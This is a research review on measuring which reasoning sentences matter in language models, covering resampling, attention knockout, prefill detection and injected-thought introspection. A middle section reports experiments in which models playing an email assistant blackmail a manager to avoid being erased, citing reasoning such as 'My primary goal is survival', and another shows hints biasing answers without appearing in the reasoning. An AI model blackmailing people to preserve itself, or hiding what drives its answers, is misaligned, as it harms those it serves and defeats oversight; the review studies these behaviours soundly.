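Bogdan and colleagues worked with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten problems from the MATH benchmark that it solved in 25–75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions had 144 sentences on average. The procedure for a sentence S has four steps:

1. The model continues 100 times from the point just after S.
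2. It continues 100 times from the point just before S, so each continuation begins with a replacement for S.
3. The researchers discard the continuations whose replacement means much the same as S. A separate model turns both sentences into vectors, and the replacement counts as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median for such pairs.
4. They compare the final answers in the two groups.

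Resampling a reasoning step is a small randomised experiment. The text before S is identical in both groups, and chance decides which sentence comes next. Any difference in the answers beyond random variation must therefore come from that sentence.

Both papers score the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

importance(S) = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Q(a) is the share of continuations that end in outcome a when S stays, and P(a) is the share when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. The score is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model answers correctly in 80% of continuations with S and in 40% without it:

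0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) = −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38

Small differences produce very low scores. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the result is only 0.02.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point out that this score does not distinguish sentences that raise the share of correct answers from those that lower it. A sentence that lowers the share from 60% to 20% also gets 0.38. They add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. Suppose half of the continuations give the right answer with or without S, but S raises the share of one wrong answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of another from 40% to 10%. S then scores 0.42, although it does not change how often the model is right.

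Subtracting one share from the other avoids both problems when only one outcome matters. Macar and colleagues used this method in a test where Qwen3-8B read a CV and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each CV and candidate name, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the effects of similar sentences. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text has already determined it. For one CV, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of invitations by 7.5 percentage points. This sentence seems to work as a reminder that an interview is not a job offer.

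### Planning and calculating

One of the mathematics problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three bits and the right answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and arrives at 19.

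The share of correct answers falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and jumps at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements the model wrote for that sentence. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that begins to convert the first digit to 0110. The other two led to the right answer, and one of them also proposes converting to decimal. The similarity filter is necessary because a replacement that restates the original plan doesn't show what happens without it.

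Making the model answer immediately after each sentence, much as Lanham and colleagues did when they cut reasoning short, misses the role of sentence 13 because the model has a new plan at that point but has not yet carried it out. On this forced-answer test, calculations had the largest effect of any sentence type. With resampling, planning and what the paper calls uncertainty management, which includes expressing doubt and going back on an earlier step, were the most important types. Bogdan and colleagues call such influential sentences thought anchors. They found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

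Calculations score low because the model would usually have done them anyway. Once its plan is to convert the number, it will multiply 6 by 65,536 every time that sentence is resampled. Du and colleagues therefore distinguish a step's effect on the chance of success from its logical necessity. A step can be essential to the solution and still score zero because the model produces it in every continuation. The filter makes such steps hard to score, since few of the replacements have a different meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten such replacements.

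Even 100 continuations give only a rough estimate of a single sentence's effect. Du and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, comparing two groups of 50 can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 392 continuations in each group. By the same formula, two groups of 100 can detect a difference of about 20 points, or about 24 if the filter discards half of the replacements. The jump at sentence 13 is large enough to trust, but most differences between individual sentences are too small. Averages over a whole type of sentence are more reliable.

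Du and colleagues gained precision by pooling neighbouring steps and looking for lasting jumps in the probability of the final answer. They tested small Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Among correct solutions, uncertainty management and self-checking steps were the most likely to cause such a shift. With thinking mode on, uncertainty management still ranked near the top, along with calculation, but planning did not.

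This supports one half of the 2025 result and casts some doubt on the other. It is only an approximate repetition because the models were smaller, the steps were blocks of text rather than sentences, and the score counted large jumps instead of averaging KL values.

A sentence's type is also a poor guide to its individual effect. In one geometry solution, the model twice writes that it may have made an error. The first time, this has no effect on the probability of its final answer. The second time, it finds a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%. Bogdan and Macar had similarly warned in an article about their method that people who only read a reasoning text often miss its most important sentences.

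### Two measures from inside the model

Resampling shows how sentence 13 affects the later text, but not which internal computation uses that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues added two measures based on the model's internals.

For the first, they recorded how much attention each head pays to every earlier sentence, leaving out the nearest ones. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60 between heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly selected heads. They attended more to sentences involving planning, uncertainty management and self-checking. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied this measure to a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the most attended.

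This explanation comes only from observing the model, so the researchers also removed heads. With all heads intact, the model solved 64.1% of a set of 32 problems. Removing 512 of its 1,920 heads cut accuracy to 27.7% when the researchers chose receiver heads, those with the most concentrated attention, and to 37.3% when they chose mostly other heads from the same layers. Removing 256 heads gave 48.8% and 52.7%, which are too close to distinguish. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but only when more than a quarter of all heads are removed.

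The second measure, attention knockout, blocks all later attention to one sentence in every layer and head, with the text held fixed, and tests how much the predictions for each later sentence change. In the number problem, blocking sentence 12, which introduces a check of the first answer, strongly changed the predictions for sentence 43, which gives the new result as 19 bits.

The next table shows how well the three measures agree. The values are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, averaged over the 20 solutions.

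| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and knockout | 0.19 |
| Knockout and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Knockout and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between knockout and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. A knockout measures only a sentence's direct effects. If it hides the sentence that proposes converting to decimal, later sentences can still use the finished conversion. Resampling measures the total effect, because it can produce a different plan that doesn't include the conversion.

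The correlations are positive in nearly all the solutions, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But with a correlation of 0.2, a sentence's rank on one measure only weakly predicts its rank on another. The measures agree more when sentences are grouped by type, although self-checking ranks high on attention and low on resampling. Attention also depends on a sentence's position in the text, and blocking it entirely puts the model in an unusual state, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

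Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deleted sentences from the text instead of blocking attention to them, then fitted a linear model to the changes in the probability of the later sentences. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, they report that their scores reflected the models' behaviour better than scores from the knockout. On a set of school mathematics problems, the improvement was up to 15–30%, depending on the model. The comparison may favour their method, because such tests usually delete the highest-ranked sentences and track the loss in probability, which is close to what the method itself does. The method takes much less compute than resampling because the model doesn't have to generate new text. However, it explains only one finished text, not what else the model might have written.

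### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

In the main scenario of *Thought Branches*, adapted from earlier work at Anthropic, a model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that a senior manager, Kyle, is having an affair and is about to erase Alex. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their reasoning before the threat may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain it.

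Macar and colleagues tested whether these sentences contribute to it. For each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, they collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

A model can undo an edit by expressing the same idea again later, so the researchers also measured resilience, the number of times they had to resample before the idea stopped reappearing. After replacing a sentence, they search the new continuation for the closest match to the original. If the match is similar enough, they resample from that point and search again. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

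All types of sentence looked about equally important under the ordinary importance score. Macar and colleagues introduced a stricter score, counterfactual++, which uses only continuations where the sentence's idea never reappears. By this measure, planning sentences stood out, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001–0.003.

With two equally common outcomes, such a score would correspond to a difference of 2 to 4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an average score of about 0.01 for two groups of 100 continuations drawn from the same even split, so the results are compatible with no effect. They may be even lower than 0.01 because one outcome was far more common than the others, which would leave any sentence little room to change the outcome.

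Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are more likely to be rationalisations than causes of the blackmail. Inserting such sentences also had almost no effect. But Macar and colleagues do not claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part in the models' behaviour. The instructions tell Alex to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails announce that it will be erased. The instructions and emails stay in the prefix when the program replaces "My primary goal is survival", so they could motivate the threat without the model writing that sentence. Editing the input to remove the planned shutdown from the emails would test this more directly.

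### Selecting continuations after the edit

The stricter score keeps only the continuations in which the original idea does not return. The replacement sentence is sampled at random, but whether the idea returns depends on everything the model writes afterwards. Selecting continuations this way can therefore create a difference that the edit did not cause, a problem that resampling alone avoids.

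Here is an invented example. A model blackmails Kyle in 60% of continuations when a certain sentence stays. The researchers replace it and generate 100 continuations:

| Continuations after the replacement | Number | Ending in blackmail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea returns | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| The idea never returns | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Replacing the sentence changes nothing overall. But if the researchers keep only the second row, they compare 30% with 60% and get a score of 0.18.

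These numbers have two possible explanations. The idea may cause blackmail, and its return in half of the continuations offsets the edit. Or the model may settle on blackmail for other reasons and mention the idea as a result. In the second case, the idea has no influence, and the filter has only selected continuations in which the model was already less likely to blackmail.

The two explanations can be separated as in the resilience test, by keeping the text up to the point where the idea returns and having the model write something else from there. Threats should become less common if the idea leads to blackmail, but continue at about the same rate if blackmail was already determined by that point. Macar and colleagues use the resilience test to find their idea-free continuations, which should reduce the bias. But the formula for the score covers both ways of obtaining these continuations,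 and those in which the idea keeps coming back are still excluded.

The low score for self-preservation is fairly safe from this objection, because selection is more likely to create a difference than to hide one, although it could cancel a real effect. The high score for planning is more doubtful. If the sentence is a plan to threaten Kyle with exposure, a continuation in which no such plan returns is very unlikely to end in a threat, so part of the score follows from how it is defined.

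The choice of examples can also distort a study's results before any editing. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests that use only questions the model first answered correctly. A model can get an answer right by following its written reasoning or by using a shortcut. Even if following the reasoning and having a shortcut are unrelated across all questions, they can become linked among the correct answers, because a model that answered correctly without following its reasoning usually had a shortcut. The blackmail study similarly included only original texts that ended in blackmail, so its results may not apply to runs in which a model writes about survival and then accepts the shutdown.

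### Handwritten and resampled insertions

Macar and colleagues also tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that express doubt, raise ethical concerns, or suggest a pause or an alternative. Some of these sentences were off-policy, meaning they were handwritten, taken from another model, or written by the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many candidates at the chosen point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

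The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The next table shows what happened within 128 characters on either side of the insertion.

| Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, plan kept | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
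| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at this point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones, but they mostly just acknowledged them instead, and changed their plans only 2.7 percentage points more often. So the large difference in the final decision does not come from how often the plan changed at first. The models may have returned to the old plan more often after a handwritten sentence, and the new plans could also have been different. A changed plan is not necessarily harmless. After one handwritten question about whether this was the right approach, a model moved from thinking about a passcode to reporting Kyle's affair.

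As the product formula showed, the same sentence after the same prefix leads to the same probabilities, whoever wrote it. So if resampled sentences have a different effect from handwritten ones, it is because the sentences differ, not because models respond more to their own text. Both kinds may be labelled "doubt" and still differ in wording, tone and content.

In one published example, the model has speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled doubt, "However, that's speculative", refers specifically to that idea, and the model drops it. The handwritten doubt, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could appear almost anywhere, so its weaker effect may be due to its vagueness rather than to being handwritten.

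Sentences the same model wrote in other contexts are a useful control because they have the model's style but don't fit the situation. They did no better than the handwritten sentences, so fit with the preceding text seems to matter more than style. To separate fit from content, researchers could write specific objections by hand, such as "There is no evidence that she has the passcode", and compare them with resampled objections to the same idea.

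A second scenario, in which the models report Kyle's misconduct instead of threatening him, gave similar results. There, 14.0% of handwritten insertions had no effect, compared with 7.1% of resampled ones. The order was reversed on MATH problems, where 32.3% of resampled insertions had no effect, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also changed the plan more often on these problems (64.7% against 55.1%), but the average local effect, on a scale of 0 to 5, was still slightly higher for resampled sentences (3.84 against 3.49).

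Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Whatever the reason, off-policy edits do not always understate the effect of a reasoning step. Resampling is still better for finding out how a model's usual sentences affect its decisions, because it tests sentences the model might write.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also reveal an influence that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they picked one reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer but contained no reference to the hint.

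They then removed the hint from the prompt, added the first sentence of this text, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added more sentences, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint, so it may have reconsidered less.

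Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, rather than making the model fix its answer at the start and then invent reasons for it. The gradual rise fits their account, and it shows that the text can pass on a preference for the wrong answer after the hint is removed.

It is less clear how much of this preference comes from the hint. If the hint raises the share of a wrong answer from 20% to 30%, up to two thirds of the hinted runs that give this answer might have given it anyway. Any text that ends in a wrong answer will also tend to lead the model there as it gets closer to the end. A good control would be to move texts that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the share rose just as gradually, the pattern would be little evidence about hints in particular.

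*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a larger transplant, which combines the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another. The two original runs had led to different actions. In 396 such pairs, the model gave the action that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60–0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning the researchers moved, and the action that matched the prompt only 0.13–0.17. Even the first 10% of the reasoning outweighed the prompt. The reasoning had this strong effect even though it was off-policy, since it came from a different situation, so the weak effects of off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario may be partly due to inserting only one sentence at a time.

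Du and colleagues left a similar hint in the prompt while they resampled. They asked the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in thinking mode, to judge 100 stories about people's behaviour. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 points. With the hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In the response they show in detail, the answer was almost certain from the start.

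This result is consistent with the gradual rise because the two experiments test different things. The first experiment removes the hint, so only the transplanted text can carry its influence. In the second, the hint can still influence every new continuation, and replacing a sentence makes little difference. The biased text is sufficient to make the wrong answer more likely, but it may not have been necessary in the original run. Researchers could test this by leaving the hint in place and substituting reasoning that the model wrote without it.

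## Models that react to edits of their own output

Replacing a sentence in a model's output changes the content, and often inserts a sentence that the model would rarely have written at that point. The model may then respond to the new content, to the poor fit, or to both. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten doubts deterred the models less than resampled ones did.

A model's probabilities depend only on the text, not on who wrote it, so any reaction to an edit must come from the text and the internal states the model computes as it reads. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) present evidence that these are enough for a model to treat its own text differently from other text. They call this on-policy recognition.

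### Entropy on a model's own text

Their main measure is entropy, which describes how undecided a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p · ln p

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the unit is the nat. The surprise of a single token is −ln p, so entropy is the average surprise the model should expect. Here are two invented sets of probabilities for "The capital of Australia is", with only three possible tokens:

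| Model | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Nearly certain | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

An entropy of 0.94 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 2.6 equally likely tokens, and 0.11 nats to about 1.1.

The chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on web text. But web text differs from the model's replies in subject, format and author, and it may simply be harder to predict.

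To rule this out, G. and Lindsey gave the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes, to five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each model then read all five models' replies as if they were its own turns in the conversation. The invented figures below show why every model has to read every other model's text.

| Author of the reply | Easier text: Llama reads | Easier text: Qwen reads | Own-text effect: Llama reads | Own-text effect: Qwen reads |
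|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Llama's lower entropy on its own reply could just mean that its writing is easier to predict. In that case, Qwen would also have lower entropy on Llama's reply than on its own. But in the real data, all five models had their lowest entropy on their own replies, even when the researchers told every model to write and read as a pirate.

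In their abstract, G. and Lindsey report that entropy is 3–4 times lower on a model's own text than on other text, across model families and sizes. But the gap depends heavily on what the model's own text is compared with, and their results don't support the claim that it holds across sizes. In models with about 2 billion parameters, the difference in entropy between a model's own replies and other models' replies was close to zero. The difference grew with size and reached 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters, equivalent to having 10–50% more equally likely tokens to choose from when reading another model's reply. They tested only two or three models of each size, all well behind the current frontier.

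The effect also depends on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. G. and Lindsey tracked a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through this stage. The base model showed no advantage on its own text. The advantage appeared after training on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extended it to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning increased it. Ackerman and Panickssery had earlier found a similar difference by asking models directly. The chat version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but not the base version, could tell its own writing from human text.

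### The surprise signal

A model's own replies contain few tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and this alone might keep its entropy low on that text. Low entropy therefore doesn't mean that the model identifies the author.

G. and Lindsey tested this with a very small output edit. They held the context fixed, appended one token from a chosen rank in the model's predictions, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. With H as the entropy before the token, S as the token's surprise and ΔH as the change in entropy, the results roughly followed a straight line:

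ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The sensitivity a was similar for the base model on web text and for the chat model both on web text and at the start of a reply. The constant β was near zero on web text and strongly negative at the start of a reply. The next table shows the resulting entropy for an invented example with a starting entropy of 1, a sensitivity of 0.1, and a β of either 0 or −0.3.

| Appended token | Web text | Start of a reply |
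|---|---|---|
| As surprising as expected (S = 1) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| More surprising (S = 3) | 1.2 | 0.9 |

A surprising token leaves the model less certain in both settings, so even a base model reacts to an unlikely edit. In a reply, the model also becomes more certain after a token that is about as surprising as usual. But the researchers measured this only at the first token of the reply, which may determine much of what follows, so β could differ in the middle of a long answer.

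To find out whether an internal signal is responsible, the researchers grouped the model's internal states by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. They then pushed the states in layers 0 to 39 of the 80-layer Llama model towards each average, leaving the text unchanged. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it.

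They could also read the model's entropy from its internal states, but steering along the entropy direction across a range of 0.93 nats moved the output by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. This is another case where researchers can decode information that has little effect where they found it. The two steering tests used different layers and strengths, so the contrast is less clean than it looks. Still, the result for surprise is good evidence that an unexpected word can affect later text through a signal about its improbability, whatever the word means.

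Low surprise can't be the whole explanation for recognition. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the same Llama model whether it had written various short texts. The model's entropy was very low on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it almost never claimed to have written them. It gave a probability of 0.85–0.88 that it had written its own summaries, but was about as confident about summaries by its base version, so a claim isn't reliable evidence that the model wrote the text.

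### A topic the model had not planned

An edit can also conflict with what the model was about to write. A chat model asked to "think of a food" and explain why it is interesting chooses from a much narrower range of foods than its base version does. G. and Lindsey take this as a sign that the chat model has settled on a topic before writing its first word.

They tested the effect of overriding that choice with a prefill, text that someone else places at the start of the model's turn. They asked the model to describe haggis and kept its opening words, "Haggis is". They then placed these words after either the haggis prompt or the open prompt about any food, and let the model continue. They did the same for seven other subjects, including hockey, mercury and Socrates.

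In all eight, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open prompt, where the topic was probably not the one it would have chosen. One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the figure's caption, the abstract and the discussion all support this result. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed an otherwise open prompt.

The prefill was in the model's own words, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the result. However, "Describe haggis" specifies more about what to write than "think of a food" does, which could lower the model's entropy even if it had never planned another topic. The base model's reversal is evidence against a general effect of this kind, but a chat model follows instructions more closely, so the effect could still occur there. A stricter test would use the open prompt in both cases and compare a prefill about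 the food the model picks most often with one about haggis.

### The planted word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model uses its earlier internal states to judge if an output was its own. Lindsey showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident.

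He then repeated the conversation, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the planted word. To get this vector, he recorded the model's state when someone asked about bread and subtracted its average state for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey tried 50 combinations of sentence and word, with three controls:

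- Adding the vector for a random other word did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone is not enough.
- Adding the "bread" vector after the planted word, while the model read the follow-up question, did not work either. The concept had to be present earlier.
- He checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the vector had not overwritten it.

He concludes that some models compare an output with what they were previously prepared to say. If they instead ignored those earlier states and worked out afresh whether "bread" fits the sentence, changing the states should make no difference.

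The controls are good, but they don't rule out that the vector made the sentence itself seem to be about bread. The word would then fit the context, and the model could accept it without using any record of an intention. The model's ability to copy the sentence shows that it could still access the words, but doesn't establish that their meaning was unchanged. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the input and recalling an intention.

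G. and Lindsey used internal states from real prompts instead of artificial vectors. They told Llama-3.1-70B that someone might have written the beginning of its reply and asked it whether this had happened. They then replaced the attention keys and values stored for the user's prompt, which the model uses at later positions.

In the five subjects where the model reliably noticed a prefill, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56–0.99. Swapping in the stored states from the matching specific prompt, such as the one about haggis, lowered that probability to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. Swapping in the haggis states when the model had chosen its own food had the opposite effect, making it wrongly report a prefill. The researchers produced this error in all eight subjects, but in only five when the swap began at the first token of the reply.

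The replacement states reflect the request for haggis as well as any plan to write about it. "Haggis is" is a sensible answer to that request, so the model may have been comparing the reply with the request rather than with a plan. As with "bread", the experiment shows that earlier states affect the model's judgement, but not that they represent an intention.

The swap worked even when it began after the model had finished its answer and was about to judge it. It also kept its full effect when the researchers removed the part along the entropy and surprise directions. Llama therefore seems to use one mechanism when it reports a prefill and another when its entropy rises, so a model may react to an edit without reporting it.

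### Objections to the injection tests

The dispute about such results is mostly about another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked if they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on large Qwen and Llama models. At the most favourable layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected the injection about as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in later layers. They conclude that models can detect that something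 is unusual without reliably identifying it, and they still count this as introspection.

A general alarm can't explain the planted-word result, because it would give the model no reason to accept "bread" and could make it more likely to disown the word. The effect depended on the injected concept matching the planted word. But a model can respond to a match without being able to name the concept, so the two findings are compatible. Lindsey also found that the two effects depend on different layers.

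In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the models' usual "Ok." in reply to the instructions with "Bread." Neither model ever claimed to detect an injection when there was none, so an obviously odd word in a model's own turn is not enough to make it report tampering with its activations.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an analysis of 14 open models, offers a simpler explanation for why models report injected thoughts. It finds that injecting a concept tends to move the logits of "yes" and "no" closer together, whatever the question. If an injection halves the gap when "no" leads by 8 logits, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, which is too small a change to notice in the answers. If "no" leads by only 2, the same halving raises it from 12% to 27%. A question about injected thoughts could therefore get more "yes" answers than "Is the Earth flat?" just because the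 gap was smaller before the injection.

On average, injection raised the likelihood of a "yes" answer no more for questions about injected thoughts than for factual questions. Individual models varied widely, with some showing a larger effect on questions about injected thoughts and others on factual questions. Whether the question asked about the injected concept or an unrelated one made no significant difference in any model.

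One reply is that the vector was still active while these models answered. *Latent Introspection* (2026) switched it off before asking, and could still recover up to 1.36 bits of information (43% of the maximum) about which of nine concepts it had injected into a 32-billion-parameter model. Lederman and Mahowald object that a trace can persist in the stored states without the model recognising it as such. Other results also conflict. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports detection without false positives across varied prompts, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no case that met Lindsey's strict criterion.

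The entropy objection is weaker against the planted-word test. If any injection made the model less sure that "bread" was an accident, injecting the vector for a random word should have had the same effect. Lindsey counted only how far denials fell below those in the control with the fewest. According to the analysis itself, some models sometimes use earlier internal states to judge whether a planted output was theirs.

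### Separating content from mismatch

For what-if tests, whether a poorly fitting edit changes what a model writes matters more than whether the model introspects. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the most advanced models sometimes recognise a prefill and sometimes drift back to their usual answer without mentioning it. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the models recognised the prefill, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they drifted back.

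If the answer stays the same after an edit, the original sentence may not have mattered, or the model may have given little weight to its replacement. If the answer changes, the cause may be the new content, or reading an unlikely sentence may have disrupted the model. Asking the model whether it noticed the edit doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it can react to an edit without reporting it.

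The most direct control is a same-meaning replacement, in which the researcher rewords the original sentence in the style of the edit but keeps its content. The full comparison for the pens problem, where the correct answer is 129, has four versions. The percentages are invented.

| Step in the reasoning | Content | Wording | Answers of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24 × 6 = 144" | Original | The model's usual style | 95% |
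| "Two dozen sixes come to 144" | Original | Unfamiliar | 85% |
| "24 × 6 = 154" | Changed | The model's usual style | 40% |
| "Two dozen sixes come to 154" | Changed | Unfamiliar | 60% |

A researcher who tried only the top and bottom rows would see a fall of 35 points and attribute it all to the false number. The second row shows that the unfamiliar wording alone accounts for 10 of them. The false number lowers the share by 55 points in the model's usual style (third row) but by 25 in unfamiliar wording, so in this example the unfamiliar wording also makes the model less likely to follow the error.

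Lanham and colleagues' rewording test can serve as a control of this kind. Rewording hardly changed accuracy on most tasks, so unfamiliar wording probably did little harm overall. However, accuracy can stay the same when changes to individual answers cancel out, and their model dates from 2023. Comparing individual answers would be safer, as would using several paraphrases, because any one of them may shift the meaning slightly.

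Replacing the model's output with a paraphrase controls for style but not for how unlikely an edit's content is. If the model assigns "154" a probability of 0.001 after "24 × 6 =", the number has a surprisal of 6.9 nats whatever the style of the edit. To control for this, the researcher can also test a harmless edit with the same surprisal, such as a correct statement that begins with an equally unlikely word. If only the false number changes the model's answer, surprisal alone does not explain the change.

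G. and Lindsey's steering method suggests a way to test the effect of the surprise signal. An experimenter could leave the false number in the text and steer the signal back to its usual level. If the model then follows the error more often, the signal had been making it less likely to do so. But steering could itself produce internal states that never occur in a normal run, so the test should include the same intervention on unedited text.

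Resampling avoids most of the mismatch, but it limits the content researchers can test. If "154" has a probability of 0.001, they would need about 1,000 samples to get it once.

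## Passive explanations and edits tested on the same model

Researchers usually check a passive explanation with edits, even though an edit can disturb the model in unintended ways. The passive method ranks parts of a run by importance. Researchers then remove the parts in that order and see whether removing the highest-ranked parts changes the output most.

### Removing the most-attended item

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran this check on classifiers that assign a question to one of ten topics or predict a review's rating. They used four datasets, with 13,548 to 650,000 test texts each. The main model design attends to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They edited only the last attention step, setting one sentence's weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. They then compared the effect with the effect of removing another, randomly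 chosen sentence.

Removing the most-attended sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But for 84.2–89.6% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. For 7.6–12.2%, only removing the most-attended sentence changed it, and for about 1–3%, only removing the random one did. One likely reason the class rarely changed is that a text may contain several sentences that each reveal its topic, such as a question that mentions sport more than once.

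They therefore removed items one after another until the class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared ranking items by attention weight with ranking them by gradient, which is how fast the decision score changes as an item's attention weight changes. An invented case with three items shows how the two rankings can differ. Let sᵢ be the score that item i would produce alone. The model chooses class A if the weighted sum of the scores is positive, and here the sum is 0.80.

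| Item | Weight a | Score s | Sum after removing only this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.25 |

The gradient of the sum with respect to each weight is s, so the gradient ranking puts item 2 first, and removing that item changes the decision. The attention ranking puts item 1 first. Removing item 1 strengthens the original decision, so it takes a second removal to change it.

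Sixteen of the trained models had an encoder that mixes information between neighbouring words or sentences. In each of these, the number of texts for which the gradient ranking required fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number for which the attention ranking did. In ten of them, the gradient ranking required fewer removals for more than half of all texts. Both rankings often required removing a large share of the items, so neither works well as a short explanation.

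Without an encoder, far fewer removals were enough, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention and gradients agree more when each state represents a single word.

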